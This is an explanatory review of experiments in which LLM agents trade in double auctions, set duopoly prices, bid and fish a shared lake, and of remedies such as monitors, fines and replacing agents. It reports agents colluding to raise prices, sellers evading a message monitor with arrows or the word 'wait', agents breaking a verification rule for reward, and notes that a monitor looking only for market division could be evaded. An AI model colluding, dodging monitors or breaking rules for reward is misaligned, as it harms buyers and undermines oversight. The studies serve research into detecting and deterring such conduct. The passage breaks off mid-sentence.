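Struski and colleagues took these numbers from the first of ten experiments in Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), in which students traded an imaginary good. Each student held a card with a private reservation price. Any buyer or seller could raise a hand and shout an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. A buyer and seller who made a deal dropped out until the next trading period. Each period lasted five to ten minutes and closed after one or two calls for final offers. The market then reopened with the same cards.

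Smith measured convergence with a coefficient

$$\alpha = 100 \cdot \frac{\sigma_0}{P_0},$$

where $P_0$ is the predicted price and $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the trade prices around $P_0$ instead of around their own average. When the predicted price is \$2.00, an $\alpha$ of 10 means that trades typically missed it by about 20 cents. In the first experiment $\alpha$ fell from 11.8 in the first period to 3.5 in the fifth. The fifth period had six trades, none of them by a buyer with a value below \$2.00 or a seller with a cost above it, so the students realised the whole \$7.50.

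Seven of Smith's other nine experiments also showed prices moving strongly towards the prediction. In one of the exceptions, only sellers could make offers, and after the first period prices stayed below the competitive level, which benefited buyers. Chupilkin's LLM agents showed the same tendency when sellers posted the prices.

Economists can still only partly explain the convergence. Gjerstad and Dickhaut proposed trading strategies that lead to prices at or near the competitive level. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) may offer the first general theory of it, but the proof assumes that traders bid the exact prices at which they are indifferent to trading. Real traders and LLM agents both hold out for better prices, so neither result implies that a market of LLM agents will converge.

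### Three models in the same market

Struski and colleagues ran the five-round market ten times with each of three models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In each run, agents using the same model filled all 22 places. Each round had 300 turns. At each turn, a program randomly picked a trader that had not yet traded, showed it the standing bid and ask and the market history, and asked whether it wanted to make an offer. The prompt told agents to maximise profit but did not mention the competitive price or explain how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading.

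The table gives averages over the ten runs for each model, beside the single session with Smith's students.

| Traders | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | Trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| | Mean price (\$) | 1.80 | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| | Dispersion (α) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Trades | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
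| | Mean price (\$) | 2.33 | 2.29 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 2.13 |
| | Dispersion (α) | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| | Efficiency (%) | 79 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Trades | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| | Mean price (\$) | 1.94 | 2.26 | 2.18 | 2.26 | 2.24 |
| | Dispersion (α) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| | Efficiency (%) | 83 | 70 | 66 | 58 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trades | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
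| | Mean price (\$) | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 2.13 | 1.82 |
| | Dispersion (α) | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| | Efficiency (%) | 47 | 59 | 56 | 36 | 67 |

None of the three markets reached the competitive equilibrium. GPT-5.4 mini came closest and was the only model with a sustained fall in price dispersion, but after five rounds its prices were still about as dispersed as the students' had been at the start. GPT-5.4's average price was often near the competitive price of \$2.00, but its number of trades did not match the equilibrium.

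Missing trades account for much of GPT-5.4's lost surplus, but not all of it. The two buyers with the highest values and the two sellers with the lowest costs could have realised 60 per cent of the surplus in two trades. In the fourth round GPT-5.4 averaged 2.2 trades but realised only 36 per cent, so its trades often involved buyers with lower values or sellers with higher costs.

### One cent at a time

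In all three markets, most new offers beat the standing one by a single cent. This is the cheapest way to get to the front of the queue, but it is slow. Suppose the bid stands at \$1.20 and the ask at \$2.80. If each turn narrows the gap by one cent, a single trade takes 160 turns, more than half the round. A buyer with a value of \$3.25 could pay \$2.80 at once and earn 45 cents. GPT-5.4 agents almost never did this. They waited for the spread to fall close to zero, and many rounds ended before it did.

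Gemini agents crossed much wider spreads, about \$0.50 on average, but their trades still fell from 5.4 in the first round to 3.3 in the fourth. Reluctance to cross the spread therefore can't fully explain the decline in trading.

GPT-5.4 mini improved its offers in smaller steps as a seller than as a buyer. Over 90 per cent of its sellers' improvements were one-cent cuts, while nearly 40 per cent of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. Supply and demand in this market are mirror images, so the difference must come from the model. It probably also explains why mini's average price stayed above \$2.00, since the buyers made most of the concessions.

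After one side made the first offer of an experiment, the first GPT-5.4 trader to respond from the other side nearly always opened at its own reservation price. This left it no profit, even though it could have started with a more ambitious offer and revised it later.

Only Gemini's reasoning was available. Its agents used more words about strategy and maximising when they moved prices in small steps, and more words such as "secure" and "guarantee" when they crossed the spread. Struski and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

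The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to the agents. Smith's students had a few minutes to trade and heard a call for final offers. The agents' prompt mentioned a cap on orders but not its size, so they couldn't tell when to stop holding out for another cent. Struski and colleagues accept that a higher cap might produce more trades, but argue that slow convergence is still a failure because the market wastes surplus until it converges.

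Struski and colleagues are more cautious about their most surprising result, that the smallest model did best. They did not design the experiment to isolate the effect of size, and three models are too few to show such an effect. In Chupilkin's continuous double auction, by contrast, the larger model, GPT-5, did better than GPT-5 mini. His agents could accept a standing offer as a separate action, while those of Struski and colleagues had to name a price that crossed it. Having the separate action may have made it easier for his larger model to close a trade.

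### The first replication

Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, had already run the same 22-trader market with ChatGPT-4.0. They concluded that language models cannot reach market equilibrium, but their results look closer to equilibrium than that conclusion suggests. The agents made five or six trades in every round, at average prices between \$2.02 and \$2.20. None of the three newer models came as close to the prediction on price and quantity combined.

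Jia and Yuan base their verdict on the lack of a trend in their "coefficient of convergence", which was 4.2, 20.0, 11.3, 11.8 and 2.7 in the five rounds. They read this as fluctuation without learning. These numbers are not comparable with Smith's because they match the gap in cents between the average price and \$2.00, not the dispersion of individual trades. A round in which very high and very low prices cancelled out would therefore score almost perfectly.

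The design of the market probably affected both the good figures and the missing trend. When trading stalled, the program sent the agents up to three "final call" reminders before closing the round, which would have discouraged the endless one-cent steps. But the program matched any posted prices that crossed and didn't require new offers to improve on a standing one, so earlier offers had less influence on the next price. Jia and Yuan also report only one session, in which prices can drift by chance. They suggest that the models cannot adapt to past results, but did not test that explanation separately.

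### What traders know about each other

The traders in these markets knew only their own reservation prices. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, varied what traders knew in a simpler double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent submitted one sealed price and could not revise it. A program then paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, until the program reached a pair whose bid was below the ask.

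In one condition the agents learned only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, and in another they learned the exact numbers. With the rankings alone, agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.7 each realised about 97 per cent of the surplus, and Claude Opus 5.5 agents about 95. With exact numbers, Gemini's share fell to 78 per cent, Claude's to 64 and Grok's to 62. The agents used the extra information to hold out for better prices. For example, if a seller with a cost of 40 knows that a buyer values the item at 80, it may ask for 70, while the buyer, who knows the cost, bids 50. Both would gain from a trade at 60, but they don't trade because the bid is below the ask.

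Exact information seems to do less harm to human traders than to language-model agents. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that human traders still converged on the competitive price when they knew everyone's values and costs, and that prices strayed from it only when some traders had market power. The comparison is loose, because those experiments studied convergence in trading markets, while Erdogan and colleagues gave their agents a single attempt.

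The results also depend heavily on the auction's format. Gemini 3.1 Pro realised 97 per cent in the sealed auction, but its preview version never realised more than 83 per cent in the market of Struski and colleagues. In a sealed auction with one offer per agent, agents cannot move prices a cent at a time.

### When sellers can talk

Smith specified that his traders converged in markets without collusion and with all offers public. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the sellers have a private channel. Both the buyers and the sellers were LLM agents, whereas most experiments on collusion among LLM agents, such as those with pricing duopolies, leave out the buyers or replace them with a formula.

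In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, five sellers each had a cost of \$80 per lot of metal, and five buyers each valued a lot at \$100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The paper calls the market a continuous double auction, but it cleared only once per round, when a program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each price at the midpoint. In the standard version, sellers could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt didn't suggest a use for it.

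The table shows the results of the three experiments. The buyers and sellers were GPT-4.1 agents except in the comparison of models, where the buyers were a mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Experiment | Condition | Mean trade price (\$), with 95% interval | Sellers' total profit (\$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | No messages | 87.71 (86.18–89.69) | 613 |
| | Messages | 90.52 (88.06–92.87) | 451 |
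| Seller model | GPT-4.1 | 91.44 (89.57–93.22) | 603 |
| | Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.37 (87.82–90.97) | 638 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.63 (86.33–90.97) | 536 |
| Outside pressure, with messages | Oversight | 86.24 (85.15–87.30) | 365 |
| | Demand for high margins | 96.26 (95.84–96.60) | 378 |
| | Both | 96.16 (95.65–96.55) | 450 |

Sellers who had a communication channel urged each other to keep prices up and avoid undercutting. Their asking prices were higher and grew more alike over time. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each seller's private reasoning for signs of coordination, and these ratings also rose. The average trade price rose by \$2.81, although the intervals for the two conditions overlap.

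Sellers did not earn more when they could exchange messages. Dividing total profit by the average profit per lot suggests roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. Each missed trade loses \$20 of surplus. The profit estimates are imprecise, but agents clearly missed many trades in both versions of the market, much as the GPT-5.4 agents did in Smith's market.

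GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, which were more willing to lower their prices to make a trade. Trade prices differed between the two, but the intervals again overlapped.

Under oversight, sellers were told in their prompt that they would lose their trading licence if caught colluding. Another LLM agent read their messages, and if it found clear collusion, the program limited all later messages to five characters. Some sellers still tried to collude, using arrows or the word "wait". Even so, sellers' asking prices became less alike and trade prices fell to \$86.24.

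The fictional chief executive of the sellers' own company warned them that they would be "decommissioned" if their margins were not healthy. Prices rose to about \$96. Adding the oversight warning about licences, which had lowered prices when used alone, made almost no difference.

### Whether high prices are evidence of collusion

Agrawal and colleagues define collusion as coordination combined with prices above the competitive level. Struski and colleagues object that a high price is evidence of collusion only if sellers who don't collude would have reached the competitive price, and LLM agents often don't reach it. They also question whether small price cuts in a stalled market are a possible signal between sellers, as Agrawal and colleagues suggest, because agents in Struski and colleagues' own market constantly made one-cent cuts with no way of sending messages.

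The markets without messages partly support this objection. GPT-5.4 mini's average price was above \$2.00 in every round, and Gemini's was above it in four of five. But GPT-5.4's was at or below \$2.00 in four of five, so agents that miss the competitive price don't always end up above it. The normal price has to be measured separately for each model.

Prices can also keep climbing without any messages. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) had ten GPT-5 mini buyers and ten GPT-5 mini sellers trade electricity for 100 rounds. Buyers could instead buy from the grid at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and sellers could sell to it at 10. The trade price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. Lotfi and colleagues think sellers kept asking for more because buyers kept accepting. Much simpler programs,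 which mostly repeated whichever price had earned the most, settled at about 16.5 cents. The GPT-5 mini price rise covered 40 per cent of the range between the two grid prices, compared with the 14 per cent of the range between cost and value by which messages moved the price in Agrawal and colleagues' market.

The objection is weaker against the comparison between sellers with and without messages. Both groups used the same model in the same market, so the group without messages shows how GPT-4.1 sellers behave when they can't talk, whether or not that behavior is competitive. The average price in that group was \$87.71, and after the first ten rounds its sellers no longer asked for more than \$90. The comparison and the content of the messages together are reasonable evidence that sellers tried to collude, and weaker evidence that their attempts raised trade prices.

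The experiment had no such control for the much larger effect of the chief executive's demand, because every seller who received the demand could also send messages. The demand gave each seller a reason to hold out independently for a high price, since it threatened individual sellers with thin margins. Agrawal and colleagues mention this possibility. Agreement among the sellers may therefore have contributed little to the price of \$96.

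Another problem is that the \$90 benchmark is only one of many competitive prices. With five sellers whose costs are all \$80 and five buyers whose values are all \$100, supply equals demand at any price between \$80 and \$100. The midpoint is a convention for splitting the surplus equally, and \$96 is just as competitive in the strict sense. The 15-cent benchmark in the electricity market is likewise the midpoint of a range of market-clearing prices.

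One of Smith's experiments suggests how sellers with equal costs can behave when they can't communicate privately. Every seller's card showed a cost of \$3.10, and there were enough sellers that the competitive price was also \$3.10, but the students kept prices about 20 cents higher. When Smith repeated the experiment with small cash payments, every trade was at \$3.10 by the third period.

Adding a sixth seller whose cost is also \$80 would give Agrawal and colleagues' market a clear benchmark. Sellers would outnumber buyers at any higher price, so \$80 would be the only competitive price. Repeating the chief executive's demand with the message channel closed would then show how much of the price increase depends on sellers being able to talk.

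## Collusion in repeated pricing and bidding, and rules against it

In the double auction with seller chat, a high price was weak evidence of collusion because there was no single competitive price. A market with two sellers, where a formula determines how much buyers purchase, gives a clearer test. In theory, the sellers charge one price if they compete and a higher price if they act as a single firm. LLM agents often settle well above the competitive price, even when not told to collude.

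### Two prices and one inequality

Economists call price-setting by rival sellers Bertrand competition, and a market with two sellers a duopoly. The standard test market comes from Calvano and colleagues, who used it in 2020 to show that Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error algorithm, can learn to keep prices high. Each unit costs a seller \$1, and seller 1's sales per period are

$$q_1 = 100\cdot\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}.$$

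The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Because the products differ slightly, a seller who undercuts the other gains many of the other's customers but not all.

When the sellers play the game once, the equilibrium price is about \$1.47, and each seller sells 47 units and earns \$22.3. A monopolist who owned both sellers would charge about \$1.93 for each product and earn \$33.75 on each. Two separate sellers can't hold that price in a single period, because either could cut its price to about \$1.66 and earn \$41.2 while the other stayed at \$1.93.

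Repetition changes this. Suppose both sellers charge \$1.93 for as long as neither has ever cut its price, and both go to \$1.47 for good after any cut. A seller who cuts then earns \$41.2 once and \$22.3 in every later period. Let $\delta$ be the value today of a dollar earned next period. Keeping the price high is at least as good as cutting if

$$\frac{33.75}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 41.2 + \frac{22.3\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

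which holds whenever $\delta$ is at least 0.39. Any seller who values next period's dollar at 40 cents or more should therefore leave the price alone. The threat is believable because charging \$1.47 is an equilibrium in each single period, so the whole arrangement is subgame-perfect. It does require that the sellers don't know which period is the last. Nobody could punish a cut in a known last period, so both would cut then, and backward induction would carry the same logic to every earlier period.

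Charging \$1.47 forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many prices between \$1.47 and \$1.93, so theory doesn't predict which one the sellers will reach. Two agents that settle on \$1.93 may have reasoned well. If so, the institution has failed, because it was supposed to give buyers low prices. Better reasoning may make the outcome worse here, unlike in a second-price auction.

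### GPT-4 sets the prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices for both sellers for 300 periods. They have since extended the study, most recently in August 2026. In each period, an agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, the prices, sales and profits it could observe from the last 100 periods, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer program, and it could communicate with the rival only through prices. The experimenters multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case the model reacted to particular numbers. The prices below are converted back to the original scale.

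Fish and colleagues compared two wordings of the instructions, both of which make long-run profit the top priority. The first, P1, adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, P2, encourages experiments with risky or aggressive prices and reminds the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". P1 agents said the same when asked, so the reminder gave P2 agents no new knowledge.

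The results cover the last 50 periods of 21 runs with each wording. P2 agents charged \$1.69 on average, about halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and earned \$28.6 each. P1 agents charged significantly more, sometimes above \$1.93, and their combined profits came close to a monopolist's. Prices also stayed high under random changes in demand and a difference in quality between the two products. When one seller used P1 and the other P2, both still priced above \$1.47, but the P2 agent charged less and earned more than the P1 agent.

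Another variation added an instruction to P2 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Impatience makes collusion harder in theory, yet the average price stayed at \$1.69. This is limited evidence against the theory because the instruction didn't say how impatient to be, and mild impatience leaves $\delta$ far above 0.39. The agents also wrote about price wars 1.7 times as often as under plain P2, perhaps because the new instruction drew their attention to the future.

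### Fear of a price war

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mention a price war. Fish and colleagues used a text-similarity measure and found that 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from P1 agents.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its insights and had the model set the price again. Prices were on average 3.9 cents higher than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting, inserted the same way, lowered prices by 3.8 cents. Deleting the insights can't explain both results, so the content of the plans influences the price. But an effect of about 4 cents is small compared with the 22 cents by which P2 agents' prices exceeded the competitive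 price, so plans to avoid a price war are probably one of several causes of the high prices.

Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the agents' prices. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, a P1 agent's next price was about 1 cent lower, and a P2 agent's was about 0.2 cents lower. P1 agents also carried over about half of any change in their own price to the next period. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments that fade over time.

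The punishments, however, look too weak to deter undercutting. If a seller permanently cut its price from \$1.93 to \$1.66, the P1 estimates suggest that its rival would eventually lower its own price by only about 5 cents. The first seller would then earn about \$39 per period instead of \$33.75. This calculation assumes that the rival would respond to a large cut as it does on average to ordinary price movements, but a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. If the estimate holds, the agents were not playing the repeated-game equilibrium. Each could have gained by undercutting but held back because it expected a price war, when the other agent would have barely lowered its price. In the match between P1 and P2 agents, the agent that undercut earned more, which fits this reading.

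### Repeated first-price auctions

The same researchers had two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in 300 consecutive first-price auctions. Both valued the item at the same fixed amount $v$ every time, which removes the reason to bid below one's value that exists when values are private and differ. If either bids less than $v$, the other can win by bidding slightly more, so in the one-shot equilibrium both bid $v$ and neither makes a profit.

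The outcome again depended on the wording. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often bid close to $v$ and earned 0.6 per cent of $v$ per auction. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5 per cent. If two such agents bid the same amount and each won half the time, a profit of 11.5 per cent would mean bids of about 77 per cent of $v$. The bidders' extra profit comes out of the auctioneer's revenue. With 12 runs per wording, the difference is statistically significant, but some of it may come from agents following the hint about low bids rather than holding back for fear of how the other bidder would respond.

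### Newer models

Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 pricing experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, at a high reasoning setting. Over 21 runs, its average price was \$1.79 and its average profit was \$27.2. Two sellers who both charged \$1.79 throughout would each have earned about \$32.5, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers, periods or runs. The researchers did not repeat the P2, implantation or auction experiments with this model.

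DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from 2025, reproduces only part of the original result. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) ran the same market 21 times with each wording. P1 again led to clearly higher prices than P2, but only 5 per cent of P1 runs exceeded the monopoly price, and the average P2 price was below \$1.47. High prices under both wordings are therefore not a general feature of LLM agents. DeepSeek-V3.1 also reacted more strongly to its rival's last price under P2, whereas GPT-4 did so under P1.

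### Replacing one of the colluders

A regulator who finds two agents colluding might replace one of them. This works on Q-learning agents, which stop colluding when they meet a new rival. Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* tested replacement on LLM agents in October 2026 with a "save-and-branch" design. The program saves a pair's complete history once collusion has formed, then continues from that point several times, changing one thing each time, so that every comparison starts from the same history.

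In the main experiment, two agents each check a piece of Python code for bugs and then accept or reject each other's work. A rule allows an agent to accept only after seeing the complete log of the other's work. The logs run to at least 2,000 characters, but each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting. However, an agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the work was in fact correct, and accepting usually earns them. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept, and so both have broken the rule. This differs from collusion in a market, where sellers keep prices high.

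The table shows the percentage of episodes in which both agents accepted after the branch point. Each model contributed 15 saved histories.

| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewards stop, and agents know it | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Rewards stop, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards stop, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
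| Rewards continue, one agent replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Rewards continue, both agents replaced | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| 10-point penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |

Pairs that never received rewards never colluded, so rewards were needed to start collusion, but memory then kept it going. When one agent was replaced and no rewards were given, the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. With rewards, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini pairs returned to collusion more often when one colluder remained than when both agents were new. DeepSeek agents colluded so readily that a remaining colluder made no difference.

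Cahyono also tried the design on Fish and colleagues' market, in a small pilot of five markets with GPT-6 Luna agents and the P1 wording. Sellers counted as colluding when both priced between about \$1.70, the midpoint of the competitive and monopoly prices, and about \$2.31, 20 per cent above the monopoly price. Three markets reached this range for a second time within 30 periods, and each continued for 10 more periods in three versions. Across the three markets, both prices were in the range in all 30 periods when both sellers were kept, in 9 of 30 when one was replaced, and in 1 of 30 when both were replaced.

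Replacement would have left buyers worse off, even though these numbers make it look successful. New agents had no record of sales to learn from, and they opened near the price ceiling in their prompt, above the monopoly price. In Fish and colleagues' own runs, that ceiling was 2.34 times the monopoly price, or about \$4.50. Markets stopped counting as collusive because prices rose above the range used to define collusion. The two markets that never counted as collusive had also stayed above the monopoly price.

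The pilot also suggests that some prices may be high because agents start near the ceiling, lower their prices gradually and stop above \$1.47, without restraining each other. Cahyono considers the pilot unusable as a test of persistence because fresh agents don't price competitively. An old pair's high price could therefore reflect either collusion or inertia.

A second pilot used Agrawal and colleagues' double auction, with seller chat and the demand for high margins. Only one of its five sessions was trading above \$92 when the program saved it. Neither removing the demand for high margins nor wiping the sellers' memories changed prices in any session, because the sellers read the last price in the public record and matched it. Each seller had one lot and there were as many buyers as sellers, so none could gain by undercutting.

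### A warning, a hidden penalty and a third seller

Asking a model about its intentions does not protect against collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT running GPT-4 in October 2024, it answered that it would not help a merchant collude. Garra instead tested three changes to the DeepSeek-V3.1 market.

The first was a warning in the prompt that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that sustained high prices may bring penalties. No penalty ever followed. The second was a penalty that the prompt did not mention. The program reduced seller $i$'s profit in period $t$ from $\pi_{i,t}$ to

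$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,t} = \pi_{i,t} - \phi_t X_{i,t}.$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the probability of detection, which rises when prices have been high over the last 25 periods or have just gone up. $X_{i,t}$ is the seller's accumulated overcharge, which grows with each unit sold above \$1.47 and fades by a tenth each period. The program subtracted the expected penalty every period instead of occasionally imposing a large fine. The third change added another seller, a simple program that picked a random price between about \$1.43 and \$1.52. This competition lowers the equilibrium price for the two LLM agents to \$1.389.

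| Change | Equilibrium price (\$) | Mean price, P1 (\$) | Mean price, P2 (\$) | P1 runs above equilibrium | P2 runs above equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.473 | 1.730 | 1.398 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.473 | 1.582 | 1.453 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.473 | 1.508 | 1.432 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.389 | 1.325 | 1.290 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The warning removed more than half of the P1 agents' overcharge, and the penalty removed most of it. The gap between the two wordings was no longer statistically significant under any of the three changes, but this is weak evidence that the gap has gone, because each cell had only seven runs. Under the warning, P1 agents still charged 13 cents more than P2 agents.

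The penalty worked better than its formula alone would suggest. Two sellers who stayed at the monopoly price would each keep about \$17 per period after the penalty, less than the \$22.3 from competing. But at a more moderate price of \$1.65, they would each keep about \$27, so colluding would still be more profitable. The agents didn't find this strategy, though a more capable model might, and Garra doesn't claim that the settings are the best possible. To apply the formula, a regulator must also know the competitive and monopoly prices, which in a real market means knowing every seller's costs and how customers respond to prices.

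Adding a third seller had the largest effect. It lowered the equilibrium price by 8 cents but lowered P1 agents' prices by 40 cents. Their prices ended up below the equilibrium, where each agent could have earned more by charging more, so the change did not simply restore competition. It is also the most expensive remedy, because someone has to run the extra firm.

### Fines in a market for quantities

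In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and the price falls as total output rises. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that LLM agents in such a market divide the products between themselves. The market has two firms and two products, and each firm makes one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50. Each product sells for $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ is the firms' combined output of that product.

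In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. With costs like these, Lin and colleagues' GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents moved quickly towards this kind of division.

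*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) compared three regimes in this market. In the first, agents simply maximised profit. In the second, the prompt also contained a written "constitution" that forbade collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a program checked the public record of quantities and prices for signs that firms were dividing the market. A firm that showed such signs received a warning, then a fine and finally a suspension, and it could return to good standing by changing its behaviour. Each round, the firm received a notice of its status, the penalties it faced and how to recover. The program never altered the quantities that agents chose.

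The study measures collusion by the concentration of each product's market (the sum of the firms' squared market shares) and by specialisation, or how unevenly a firm spreads its output over the two products. Competing firms also specialise a little because of their costs, so the study compares both measures with their values in the one-shot equilibrium. It then grades each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion, such as a complete division of the market).

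Each regime had 90 runs, with GPT-5 mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against themselves and each other. Sanctions lowered the average tier from 3.1 to 1.8, a difference of 1.28 standard deviations. They also cut the share of severe runs from 50 per cent to 5.6 per cent. The written prohibition did not reliably improve outcomes.

The tiers can miss a cartel that doesn't divide the market. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of both products. The total is 60 units of each, the price is 70 as before, and each firm earns 1,500, which is still more than it would earn by competing. But the market shares are equal and neither firm specialises, so this run would count as tier 0. If the monitoring program looked only for division, an agent could also use this strategy to avoid sanctions. The fall in the average tier is good evidence that agents stopped dividing the market, but it doesn't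 establish that buyers paid less.

### Making compliance pay

The experiment is meant to support a broader thesis from a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*. In that paper, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training and instructions can't guarantee good behaviour once agents interact, because agents that each faithfully pursue their assigned goal can still end up colluding. They say designers should therefore also ask which environments make obeying the rules an agent's best reply, even if the agent doesn't care about the rules.

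For collusion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express this as

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi,$$

where $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit per round from colluding, $p$ is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and $S$ is the expected cost of that sanction. In the example above, dividing the market brings each firm an extra 356 per round. If monitoring catches a firm in one round out of four, the sanction has to cost it at least 1,420 or so. If detection takes several rounds, the sanction has to outweigh the extra profit from all of them.

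The Cournot results are consistent with this thesis but don't test its central claim in isolation. The third regime combined real losses with a new notice every round, whereas the second had only a fixed text, so some of the improvement may come from specific, repeated reminders. A fourth regime with notices but no fines would show how much. Garra's hidden penalty is a cleaner test of the money alone, because agents saw lower profits and no explanation. It lowered prices, though in one model and a few runs. His text-only warning also had some effect, so the failure of the written prohibition in the Cournot market may not extend to other models, games or wordings.

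Cahyono's results suggest that explaining a penalty matters. Taking 10 points from an agent for each unverified acceptance had no significant effect in any of the three models. When a message named the violation, the same penalty cut collusion among GPT-6 Luna agents from 83 to 19 per cent. The failure of the unexplained penalty doesn't count heavily against the thesis, because the penalty was too small to make compliance clearly better. An agent that accepted correct work without verifying it earned 10 points and lost 10 to the penalty, while rejecting the work earned nothing, so an agent that trusted its partner's work had no reason to prefer either. A larger unexplained penalty might have worked, but the experiment didn't include one.

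No penalty could have made the rule workable in that experiment, because complete logs exceeded the message limit. When Cahyono lifted the limit and planted faulty work, agents that had colluded read the logs and, even with no penalty, accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

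## A shared fishery, with and without self-made laws

A lake shared by fishers is a common-pool resource, meaning that anyone in the group can draw on it and that overuse destroys it. The designer wants the fishers to hold back so that the fish survive, whereas restraint among rival sellers makes buyers pay more. The risk is that each agent will take as much as it can. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim to test LLM agents in this position.

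### The arithmetic of the lake

Five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch, and then the program reveals all the catches. The agents discuss them freely, and the fish left in the lake double. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one unit at a time. Fishing ends after 12 months, or sooner if the stock falls below 5 tons.

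If the stock is $h$ and the agents catch $x$ in total, next month's stock is

$$h' = \min\big(100,\; 2(h-x)\big).$$

If the agents catch 50 tons from a full lake and leave 50, the lake refills. Each agent can therefore catch 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over 12 months.

A slightly larger catch empties the lake quickly. Suppose each agent takes 12 tons a month. The first month's catch of 60 tons leaves 40, which grows to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grows to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons, but only 40 are left. Each agent ends up with 32 tons instead of 120. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty at once and each agent's total is 20 tons.

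### What self-interested agents would do

Suppose everyone knows that month 12 is the last. Fish left in the lake after that month are worthless, so every agent asks for as much as possible and each gets about a fifth of the stock. In month 11, a ton left in the lake would grow to two, but the agent that left it would get only a fifth of those, or 0.4 tons, so it does better to take the ton now. The same reasoning applies to month 10 and every earlier month, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the agents empty the lake in the first month. An agent that had the lake to itself would get both tons, so it would leave the fish to grow.

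Without a known last month, restraint can also be an equilibrium. Suppose each agent catches 10 tons for as long as everyone else does, and all of them grab what they can after any larger catch. An agent that breaks the agreement does best by taking 60 tons at once, which is everything the other four leave. With $\delta$ again as the value today of next period's income, restraint pays if

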